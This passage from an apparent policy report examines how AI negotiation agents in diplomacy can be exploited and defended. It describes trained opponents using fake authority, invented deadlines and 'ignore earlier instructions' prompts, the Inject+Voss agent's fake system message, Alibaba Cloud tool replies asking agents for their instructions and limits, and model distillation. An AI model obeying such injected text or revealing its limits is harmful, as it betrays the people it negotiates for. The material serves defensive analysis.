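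The opponent won the least against GPT-5.2, largely because GPT-5.2 refused deals more often than the other models. When it did accept, its deals were nearly as bad as those of GPT-OSS-120B. The surpluses in every deal add up to 40, but the two sides' average surpluses for GPT-5.2 add up to only 26, so it must have made a deal in 13 of the 20 negotiations (13 × 40 ÷ 20 = 26). In those 13 deals its surplus averaged about −20, which means it accepted roughly 10 points out of 100. Kimi-K2 made a deal every time and lost much less.

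The trained opponent also earned more than the original against all six models in three other games: an auction, a sale, and a project that two contributors must fund together. In the project game, each contributor gains 70 points if their combined payments reach 100. The trained opponent got GPT-OSS-120B to pay the full 100 while paying nothing itself.

Twenty negotiations are enough to reveal a weakness this large, but not to measure it precisely. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval around the opponent's 39.1 points runs from about 25 to 53. Twenty negotiations without a terrible deal would prove little, since a system that accepts such deals 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of accepting none in 20. GPT-5.2 is several releases behind OpenAI's current models, which may resist such an opponent better.

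### The tactics it found

The researchers didn't tell the opponent which tactics to use. They grouped its messages afterwards, and several kinds recurred across the games.

| Tactic | Why it can work | A suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as an auditor, organiser or other authority | The model defers to the supposed official and accepts "standard" terms | Give the other side's messages no authority over Chancery |
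| Making false claims about the software, such as that it displays the two shares the wrong way round | The model loses track of who benefits | Have ordinary software calculate each offer's value |
| Inventing a spending cap or a deadline | A bad offer appears to be the only one available | Ask for evidence, and compare the offer with no deal |
| Opening with an extreme demand and a short menu of similar ones | The model bargains from the opponent's starting point | Set a target before the talks |
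| Asking repeatedly for the lowest acceptable offer | The model reveals its limit or hints at it | Keep the limit out of the model |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics rather than prompt injection. In several of their examples, however, the opponent tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which resembles prompt injection. Safeguards against injection would help in those cases but would do little about an invented deadline, because it is a lie that contains no instructions.

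### Repairing the system with added rules

To repair the target model, the researchers picked out the negotiations in which it had lost the most, asked it to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the start of its instructions. They did not change the model's weights.

All six models then finished above zero in the bargaining game against the same opponent. GPT-OSS-120B rose from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2 rose from −13.1 to 9.3, the best result. MiniMax-M2.5 reached only 1.55. These are large gains, and the rules prevented the worst losses, but the models were still not good negotiators, since an even split would have given each of them 20.

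The choice of opponent is the main weakness in this evidence. The rules came from that opponent's successes, so they were bound to suit its tactics. In preliminary results from Wang and colleagues, the repaired models did well against newly trained opponents in most settings, while a minority needed further rounds of training and repair. Caution is warranted because some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke consisted only of extra text in the prompt.

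Arden should therefore treat added rules as an easy first repair and also test the repaired Chancery against honest opponents. A system that has learned to discount every deadline may reject a good offer that really expires on Friday.

New opponents can also come from outside the ministry. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a research competition, rewards agents for both the deals they make and how well they mislead the other side. Arden could borrow ideas from past entries without showing anyone Chancery.

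A change of model calls for a new test even if nobody has reported a problem. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same auction 30 times with each of two small models. Under the rules, each bidder did best by offering exactly what the item was worth to it. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so a test that checked only who won would have found no difference. But the winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions with one model and in only one with the other.

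### A check outside the model

GPT-OSS-120B's deals broke a rule that ordinary software can enforce: never accept less than you would have without a deal. Arden could apply such a reservation value check to Chancery in four steps:

1. Chancery enters every binding offer or acceptance in a form with fixed fields, such as the annual quota and the length of the agreement. The covering letter is separate and commits Arden to nothing. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, separate offers from messages in this way so that software can evaluate them.
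2. The separate program that holds the reservation value, which Chancery can't read or change, calculates the deal's value to Arden and compares the two.
3. If the value is too low, the program blocks the form and reports this only to a diplomat, so that a hijacked Chancery can't search for the limit.
4. If the value is high enough, the form goes to a diplomat for the usual approval.

In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, this check would block every deal that gave the target less than 30 points. GPT-OSS-120B would have finished with zero instead of −25. A fake auditor or a story about reversed displays couldn't change the outcome, because the program reads only the numbers.

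An opponent that learns would soon lower its demand from 95 points to 70. That leaves the target exactly 30, which passes the check, and the opponent takes the whole surplus of 40. Something similar happened in the sale game, where the seller's cost was 40 and the item was worth 80 to the buyer. Training raised the buyer's average surplus against GPT-5.2 from 17.85 to 36.75, which implies an average price of 43.25 if every negotiation ended in a sale. A sale at that price passes the check, though the buyer keeps more than nine-tenths of the surplus.

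For Arden, a quota of 30,100 tonnes would pass. If Arden could have obtained 38,000, as in the earlier illustration, it would lose 7,900 tonnes a year in a deal its software had approved. It would help to add a second threshold, perhaps 36,000 tonnes, below which the program would warn a diplomat without blocking the deal.

Albayaydh and Zhao built a checker that also blocks some messages and warns about others. It returns messages that break the negotiation's rules and forwards others with a note, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's last one. In 30 negotiations per condition, the checker made results more consistent but barely changed the average. One model captured an average of 78.2% of the available value with the checker and 75.8% without it, and the other captured 82.8% with it and 83.5% without it.

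A minimum-score check can also miss wasted value when a deal covers several issues. Albayaydh and Zhao give the example of two sides dividing 100 units each of two goods. One side values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other side values them the opposite way. If they split both goods evenly, each side gets 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200. The even split looks fair and would pass a check that requires at least, say, 120 points, but it wastes a quarter of the possible value.

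The check also can't stop Chancery from revealing a secret in the covering letter or turning down a good offer. And it depends on the limit being right. If Belmark's false catch figures convinced Arden's officials that the cod stock was collapsing, the officials might lower the reservation value themselves, and the program would enforce the wrong number.

### The MIT competition

People can exploit a negotiating agent without an automated search. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated with one another over furniture prices, a rental contract and an employment contract. The agents scored points for the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created for both sides, the impression they left on their counterparts and the speed of agreement.

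Reports of the competition's size differ. An early version of the paper gives 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, while the July 2025 revision gives 278 participants across both rounds and 180,098 negotiations. The larger total includes 64,262 negotiations from a preliminary round. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with the other 196 in both roles in three exercises, which makes 197 × 196 × 3 = 115,836 negotiations. The earlier figure of 120,000 is evidently this number rounded up.

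One entrant, Taivo Pungas, won the prize for most value claimed with an agent called Inject+Voss, which used prompt injection to make opposing agents disclose their private positions. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opening one to the final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. Whenever a counterpart later proposed something worse than it had disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it could possibly accept that.

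Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12th percentile for the impression it left on its counterparts, which hurt its overall score. Those counterparts were other AI agents, which rated it using a questionnaire designed for people. In a separate check on 228 cases, AI ratings correlated moderately well with those of human negotiators (r = 0.58), so a human delegation might well have resented the agent too.

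Simpler tricks also worked. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas recalls that an agent could often get a reply close to the other side's limit by claiming to have lost its record of that side's offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several small models acting as sellers often disclosed their reservation prices early without being tricked, although their instructions forbade it. Pungas recommends leaving arithmetic and limits to conventional programs. He has a commercial interest in that advice because he works for a company that sells negotiation software, but the evidence supports it.

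The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing its aims, ranking the issues and setting a point at which it would walk away. This is a useful model for Chancery, as long as the other side cannot access the preparation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a highly successful agent that prepared this way and was told to hide its reasoning from its counterparts.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that the organisers chose partly because it was cheap. They told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that it would rely on the participants' instructions. A current frontier model would probably be much harder to fool with a fake system message.

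### Strategies nobody would think of

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft looked for tactics that fool AI models but not people. They suspected that models learn to resist manipulation that works on people, because people write the training examples and design the tests. Tactics that no human would fall for may therefore receive little attention.

To find such tactics, the researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects as remote from trade as ancient history and neural networks, and had it turn each one into about a dozen bargaining strategies, about 30,000 in all. A buyer used these strategies on a seller of coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so the seller lost money on any sale below $4.

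When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without the strategies, it never made a losing deal. Against the strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a very small model, in 17.1%. The successful strategies included inventing an international convention that capped the price of coffee and a payment system that supposedly could not process a higher price. The same models resisted familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers.

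The 0.5% loss rate is an average over thousands of strategies, most of which presumably failed. An attacker could find the few that worked and use only those. Arden could make a stronger test than either method alone by starting the search with Microsoft's odd strategies and keeping the profitable ones. It would also need about 600 negotiations, rather than 20, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.5% of the time. At the prices in Vaccaro and colleagues' paper, 1,000 negotiations between small models cost less than $2. Frontier models cost far more, but a ministry could still afford several hundred negotiations.

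The invented convention shows why diplomatic software needs its own fixes. Chancery can't ignore a treaty cited by a stranger, as a shopping agent safely can, because real treaties limit what Arden and Belmark may agree. It should check an official collection for any treaty the other side cites, and pass the question to a lawyer if it finds nothing.

Other research suggests that models bargain poorly even against opponents that weren't trained to beat them. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, compared models' choices in auctions, markets and public goods games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The models conceded too much, gave way to extreme opening offers and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. *The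 Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that agents in simulated consumer markets could overspend or accept unreasonable deals. Some of the failures Arden finds in its tests may therefore be due to poor bargaining in general, which needs fixing just as much.

### How far price games resemble diplomacy

Price games suit this kind of testing because each one ends in a number. A fishing agreement is harder to score because it may also cover inspections, access to ports and what happens if the stock declines. Arden's officials would have to decide how many tonnes of cod they would give up for the right to inspect Belmark's boats, and they may disagree. Chancery can give away any terms they leave out without lowering its score, so a trained opponent will learn to ask for any of those terms that benefit it. This can be useful because it shows officials what they forgot to value.

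A good practice opponent is also harder to find when a negotiation covers many issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told models what the other side wanted in negotiations over several issues. The models described those preferences accurately, but knowing them didn't reliably improve their results. An untrained model playing Belmark might know all of Arden's priorities and still bargain badly, so Arden would learn little from beating it.

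Another difference is that the MIT negotiations were one-off encounters, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings could change the best strategy. Belmark will have to negotiate with Arden again next year, and if Arden caught Belmark inventing a treaty, it would trust Belmark less in every later round. This should discourage the crudest tactics. But a patient government could also be honest about small matters for years and then lie once, when the quota is at stake, and a ten-turn game can't test for that.

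In these games a deal is final as soon as both sides accept it, whereas Arden's cabinet and parliament might have to approve the quota. They would probably reject a disastrous agreement but are less likely to notice a mediocre one, since few of their members know what Arden could have obtained. Even a rejected agreement shows Belmark what Arden's negotiators were willing to accept.

Domestic politics also makes honest claims resemble manipulation. Belmark's minister might warn that parliament will reject any quota for Arden above 33,000 tonnes. This sounds like the invented spending cap in a price game, but the minister may be telling the truth. If Arden fixed Chancery by making it disbelieve all such limits, Arden could lose a deal worth having. Some test opponents should therefore have real limits, and Chancery should lose points for driving them away.

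The largest difference may be that Wang and colleagues' opponent could practise against an unchanging target again and again, learning its exact earnings each time. Belmark meets Chancery in one set of talks, with diplomats reading every reply. It would have trouble practising this way during the talks, but it could rehearse in private if it obtained a copy of Chancery or built a close imitation.

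## Keeping an adversary from predicting or copying the system

How close an imitation Belmark needs depends on what it wants to learn. It may be after Chancery's instructions, Arden's secret limits, the system's habits of decision, or the model itself. The amount of questioning that each requires differs enormously, so a defence that protects one may do nothing for another. (The amounts in the table are rough.)

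| Target | What Belmark could do with it | How much questioning it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, the ministry's standing orders to the model | Write messages that exploit gaps in the orders | One successful trick |
| Secret limits, such as 30,000 tonnes | Offer Arden the least it would accept | A handful of answers |
| Habits of decision, such as how the system reacts to threats | Predict Arden's advice before making a move | Hundreds of answers, or a record of past moves |
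| The model itself | Rehearse in private without limit | Millions of answers, unless Belmark can buy or steal the model |

### Questions and past moves

Belmark can question Chancery without appearing to. Suppose it sends drafts with quotas of 26,000, 29,000 and 32,000 tonnes over several weeks. If Chancery flatly rejects the first two but answers the third with a question about inspections, Arden's limit probably lies between 29,000 and 32,000. Belmark can infer this even though a diplomat approved each reply and no single reply contained a secret. Belmark will read the replies together, so someone at the ministry should do the same from time to time.

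An adversary can also learn from Arden's past, and access controls can't protect what other governments already have. Slunkin suggests that the US State Department train models on its counterparts' negotiating styles, earlier positions and official rhetoric. At a more advanced stage, American diplomats might practise against a "virtual twin" of the person they are about to meet. Belmark could do the same to Arden, using its own notes of every previous round of fisheries talks.

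Diplomats have always studied their opponents. A human negotiator eventually retires or moves to another post, but software may keep the same habits until someone changes it. If Arden used Chancery in ten sets of talks at once, ten governments could also share what they learned about how it negotiates.

### Alibaba Cloud's requests to visiting agents

An outsider can also ask an agent for its instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December 2026. A developer was using an AI agent with the official tool for controlling servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned a long message addressed to the agent instead of the usual answer. The message asked for the computer's login name and internet address, and for the agent's model, task, instructions, limits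 and permitted tools.

The developer had not supplied any of this information, and his requests did not require it. Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a security measure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. The company said it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop sending such prompts and to take countermeasures only if it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

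That explanation does not account for why the developer could also trigger the message with a single request. His earlier heavy use may have marked his account in some way. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. There is no evidence that any agent returned the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

Whatever the motive, the last four items on the list are what Belmark would most like to know about Chancery. The request came over a verified connection from a supplier the customer had chosen, so a list of approved addresses would not have blocked it. Arden should treat replies from its suppliers' tools as untrusted text, and write Chancery's instructions assuming that Belmark will one day read them. Belmark would learn a great deal from an instruction to concede on inspections if it asks twice, and little from one to refer legal questions to a lawyer.

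### What public tests reveal

Arden bought its model from a supplier, and Belmark can probably buy the same one. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and model families could cause related failures across ministries and allies. An attacker who found a weakness in Chancery might be able to use it against several of Arden's allies.

Public tests of models' foreign policy preferences save an adversary some work. The best known is the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD) benchmark, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They varied the countries in the scenarios to make 66,473 questions, each with two or three courses of action, and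 put them to seven models from 2024.

The models differed most on escalation. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. When the choices included a middle option, such as a threat of force, Gemini usually chose it. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes a follow-up study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios.

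A rival that knew which model a crisis team used could estimate how likely the team was to receive aggressive advice. The effect of the middle option may be even more useful to the rival, since it suggests that making a compromise available at the right moment could steer the advice.

But these results are averages from multiple-choice questions in English. Ministries may have replaced the models tested, and officials can ignore a model's advice. CSIS reports that Qwen2 chose escalation almost 45% of the time, which is a poor guide to what it would advise in a particular crisis.

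A rival with the same model can ask it about the actual crisis. Jensen and colleagues set the open models to give their most probable answer every time. If Arden ran Chancery that way, Belmark's copy would normally give the same advice in response to the same text. Belmark would still need Chancery's instructions and the documents Chancery had been given, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Arden therefore has a reason to protect the instructions even if they contain no secrets.

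The researchers keep the full set of questions private so that they can test future models fairly. This does little to stop a foreign ministry, which can write its own scenarios using the published method. According to *Hawkish AI?*, CSIS also adds newly released models to a public dashboard.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

Experiments with the board game Go show how valuable private practice can be. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat it:

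1. They ran a copy of KataGo whose behaviour never changed. The attacker could see how the copy evaluated any position, but not its weights.
2. The attacker played against the copy and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
3. When planning a move, the attacker used the copy to predict KataGo's replies.
4. As the attacker improved, the researchers gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play.

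The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, a mistake that a human can easily learn to avoid. Human experts could copy the trick and use it against several other superhuman Go programs.

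Later defences stopped the original attack much better than they stopped new ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these defences.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the attack | None | Up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few per cent | Up to 90% |
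| A program built on a different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Breaking the first defence took 8% as much computing as building it. Giving the defended program more time to search for moves helped in some cases, but after the nine rounds the last attacker still won 42% of games at the highest search setting.

The third row is the most encouraging for Arden. The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, rarely beat it, but an attacker that could practise against the program usually won. If this carries over to diplomacy, a copy of a similar system would help Belmark much less than a copy of Chancery itself.

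The KataGo result may not carry over exactly. Every game of Go has a clear winner, and an attacker can play huge numbers of them, whereas a fisheries agreement is hard to score. Belmark could make this easier by training opponents on simplified negotiations, as Arden does in its own tests. However, a diplomat can stop Chancery from making an absurd move, a safeguard KataGo did not have.

### Copying a model through its answers

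In model extraction, an attacker can imitate a model without access to its weights by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them. Developers call this kind of training distillation and routinely use it on their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

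The US government then made its own accusations. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that they spread their requests across many services to hide the requests' origin.

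Moonshot denied the claim about K3. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, attributed the model's gains to original architecture. According to the same report, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, 华尔街见闻 reports in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

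China's government rejected the September advisory. Its foreign ministry urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

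Outside experts also doubted the July claim. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for it, though the September advisory later gave more detail. Xia's timing argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but weaker against the idea that those answers helped in the last stage of training, since MiniMax reportedly needed only a day to start collecting from a new model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as very uneven, with large gains for some abilities and mostly routine data processing otherwise.

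For a foreign ministry, the scale matters more than who is right about K3. Belmark's delegation could never exchange millions of messages with Chancery, but it can buy the general abilities from a supplier and only needs to copy what Arden added, such as its priorities and its habits under pressure. A few hundred letters might be enough for a rough imitation, though nobody outside government seems to have tested this.

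### A worked example: the secret minimum

Randomness can protect a system whose habits an opponent knows well. Suppose a rival makes a single offer to split 100 points with a diplomatic AI, and gets nothing if the AI refuses. If the rival knows the AI will accept 40, it will offer 40 and keep 60.

Now suppose the AI's owner uses software to pick a secret minimum at random, with every value from 40 to 60 equally likely, and the AI must refuse anything lower. The rival knows the range but not the value picked.

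| Offer to the AI | Chance of acceptance | Rival's share if accepted | Rival's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25% | 55 | 13.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 55 | 75% | 45 | 33.75 |
| 60 | 100% | 40 | 40 |

The rival does best by offering 60, because each extra point it gives up is worth less than the added chance of a deal. The AI's owner gains 20 points. If the draw leaks, the rival offers the minimum each time, which averages 50. The owner then loses 10 points on average, half the benefit of the scheme.

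The result depends on the rival having only one offer. If it can raise its offer a point at a time, it will soon find the minimum, and the owner again gets about 50. Drawing a new minimum for every offer would be worse, because the rival could keep offering 41. With a 5% chance of acceptance each time, it would have about a 95% chance of success within 60 offers. The owner should draw once for each negotiation and limit the number of offers it will consider.

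What the rival would get without a deal matters too. Suppose each side would get 40. The rival's best offer is then 50, which the AI refuses half the time. The AI's owner averages 45, slightly more than 40, but half the talks fail even though both sides would have preferred a deal. Drawing the minimum from between 40 and 50 would work better, because the rival would still offer 50 and the AI would always accept. If Arden misjudged how badly Belmark needed an agreement, it could easily lose the cod quota by using a secret minimum.

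The rival must also believe that the AI will refuse a profitable deal. If the rival would believe an open promise to refuse anything below 60, the owner could make that promise instead and have no secret to protect. With the random draw, however, the AI has to refuse fewer reasonable offers if the rival misjudges.

### Choosing defences

Keeping the reservation value in a separate program is still the safest way to stop an adversary from learning it through questioning, but the diplomat who sees the program's answers must avoid revealing the value through a pattern of refusals.

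Query limits work well against copying but badly against probing, because an attacker needs millions of answers to copy a model's abilities but only a few to find one of its limits. Attackers can also easily avoid per-account limits by spreading their queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported come to only about 670 per account, which a busy customer might produce legitimately.

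Broader measures may do better. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's early finding that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. But an attacker can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to block. Arden has an advantage over a public service because it can identify everyone who uses Chancery. Arden must also protect the logs, since a thief could get the same data from them without querying Chancery.

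Anthropic encrypts its models' reasoning, partly because reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. For a similar reason, Arden should send Belmark only the final letter, never the analysis behind it.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copies turn out worse. This is risky even for a company. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned a policy of silently interfering with some answers about machine learning after an outcry from researchers. A ministry has more to lose, because if Belmark discovered that Arden's system gave deliberately misleading answers, it would doubt honest ones too. The system could also mislead Arden's own diplomats if it mistook them for copiers.

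Private tuning makes Chancery different from the model that Belmark can buy. Jensen and colleagues argue that training and instructions can shape a model's foreign policy preferences, so published results for the original model may not apply to Chancery. But Arden tuned Chancery on records of old negotiations, and Belmark has its own records of the ones it took part in. Arden could add confidential memos that Belmark has never seen, but a model sometimes repeats its training text, so an attacker might be able to extract those secrets. Training on invented cases that reflect Arden's priorities would be safer.

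Randomly varying the system's behaviour helps less than it seems to. Suppose Chancery adds a random amount to each counteroffer, typically about 1,000 tonnes up or down. An opponent that averages 25 offers reduces the typical error to about 200 tonnes, because the random amounts largely cancel out. The randomness also makes it harder for Arden's own staff to notice mistakes. Changing the system between rounds of talks may be more useful, since Belmark would have to learn its habits again. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which defences update while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test it.

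### When predictability is useful

States sometimes want others to be unsure how they would respond. In *Automatic Diplomatic*, Selva-Radov discusses the United States' long-standing vagueness about whether it would defend Taiwan, which is meant to deter China from invading. If China could simulate American leaders' decisions with confidence, it could attack when it expected a weak response, and the vagueness would deter it much less.

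An aggressor that can predict responses may attack when an uncertain one would not. Suppose, for illustration, that an aggressor gains 10 points if nobody responds to its attack and loses 30 if someone does. It gains on average from attacking only if the chance of a response is below 25%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it never attacks, but if it can predict every response perfectly, it attacks in the half of crises where none would come.

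The argument assumes that predictions would be very accurate. Selva-Radov points out elsewhere in the essay that there are few historical examples for training such systems and that old lessons may not apply today. A simulation of American leaders would have the same problem. However, if those leaders relied heavily on an AI adviser, China could try to copy the adviser, which might be easier than predicting people. A wrong prediction made with high confidence might be the most dangerous outcome, since it could encourage an attack that both sides would regret.

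Secrecy also has a drawback for a state that really would respond. The state wants its opponent to know this, because a threat can't deter an opponent that doesn't believe it. Disclosure can also reassure an opponent. Belmark is less likely to panic if it knows that Arden has forbidden Chancery to recommend sending patrol boats without a minister's request.

Selva-Radov therefore proposes that states agree on honesty rules for diplomatic AIs and let one another check compliance through regular "algorithmic inspections". The model is Cicero, Meta's program for the game Diplomacy, whose developers made it largely honest by penalising actions that didn't match its stated intentions. Once states trusted one another's systems, the systems could exchange data over a kind of hotline.

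This conflicts with the evidence from Go, where attackers needed only a copy they could question freely. An inspector with that much access to Chancery could train an opponent to beat it. A safer inspection might work like this:

1. Arden and Belmark agree on a few rules to check, such as never proposing force without a minister's request.
2. Arden publishes a digital fingerprint of Chancery's software and weights.
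3. Inspectors test the system on Arden's premises, with invented limits and a fixed number of questions.
4. They report only whether it followed the rules.
5. Arden later proves that the system in use matches the fingerprint.

For the last step, Selva-Radov suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Arden could use one to prove to Belmark that it hadn't swapped the system, while keeping the weights secret. This wouldn't rule out a backdoor or guarantee that the system would behave well in situations the inspectors never tried.

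Inspections also can't guarantee that an honest system's statements are true. If Arden's officials gave Chancery false catch figures, it could repeat them over the hotline. Belmark might then trust the figures more than if a diplomat had presented them, so each side should keep checking the other's claims against its own evidence. The hotline would also let each state send text directly to the other's system, so it should carry only fixed fields.

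Arden can reasonably keep its reservation value secret while letting Belmark verify the rules on force. The difficult cases are habits that Arden has reason both to hide and to reveal, such as how quickly Chancery advises retaliation when a patrol boat crosses the line. Belmark could use knowledge of the exact threshold to send boats just short of it every week, but might cross it by accident if it had no idea where the threshold was.

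## Choosing who supplies and hosts the model

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI helps prepare for international negotiations. He said a user can load data into a model, ask what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how to make the draft reflect Russia's position more fully and with stronger arguments. According to Prime's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам* (2026), he also warned against relying on AI alone and said people must always check its work.

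Dmitriev did not name the model. He said that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but this does not show that he had used one. APN thought it unclear whether he meant a Russian model, because he had recently described his conversations with Grok, an American chatbot. Life.ru's *Дмитриев допустил использование российских нейросетей на переговорах* (2026) reports that on 25 November Dmitriev cited Grok's ranking of countries by the availability of their energy resources, with Russia first. None of these reports shows that he used Grok to prepare an agreement.

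It would matter a great deal if he had, because someone who asks how a draft could better address Russia's concerns has to state those concerns, and the company that runs the model can read them. Arden would run the same risk with any model it doesn't host itself.

### Four arrangements compared

Suppose Arden is replacing Chancery's model. It could use a foreign company's service, hire a domestic company to run a model in the government's own cloud, download an open-weight model and run it on the ministry's machines, or use a model that a public institution has built.

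| | Foreign commercial service | Domestic service in a government cloud | Open-weight model on the ministry's machines | Publicly built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the queries? | The supplier, its cloud host and perhaps its government | The supplier's staff, cloud administrators and domestic agencies with legal powers | The ministry's administrators | Whoever hosts it |
| Who can change the model? | The supplier, at any update | The supplier, on terms the ministry can negotiate | The ministry, and the developer before the download | The same, if the ministry runs it |
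| Who can cut off access? | The supplier or its government | The supplier or the domestic government | Nobody, for the copy in hand, but new versions may stop | The same, and new versions also depend on public funding |
| Who can copy the weights? | Thieves or insiders at the supplier | Thieves or insiders at the supplier or the cloud | Anyone can download the original; a thief would want the ministry's tuned version | The same, if the developer publishes the weights |
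| What capability does the ministry give up? | Little | A lot, unless the country has a strong developer | Several months of progress, or more if it lacks powerful chips | Probably the most |

The host can read queries even when they are sent over an encrypted connection, because the model needs readable text to work on. A contract can forbid the supplier to store queries or train on them, but a foreign ministry would struggle to check that the supplier complied. Confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, offers more protection, but the ministry must still trust the hardware's maker.

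The host's nationality matters as well as the location of its servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a suitable legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Arden. If a service marketed as domestic rents space from an American cloud company, its data may therefore still be within reach of such an order.

Few countries have a domestic developer that can compete with the best. The United States does, and France's armed forces ministry can use Mistral. Even a domestic supplier does not remove the risk from insiders, as the investigation into the agency behind Albania's Diella suggests.

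### The dispute over an American "kill switch"

Foreign customers can lose access to an American model quickly, as they did in June 2026. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

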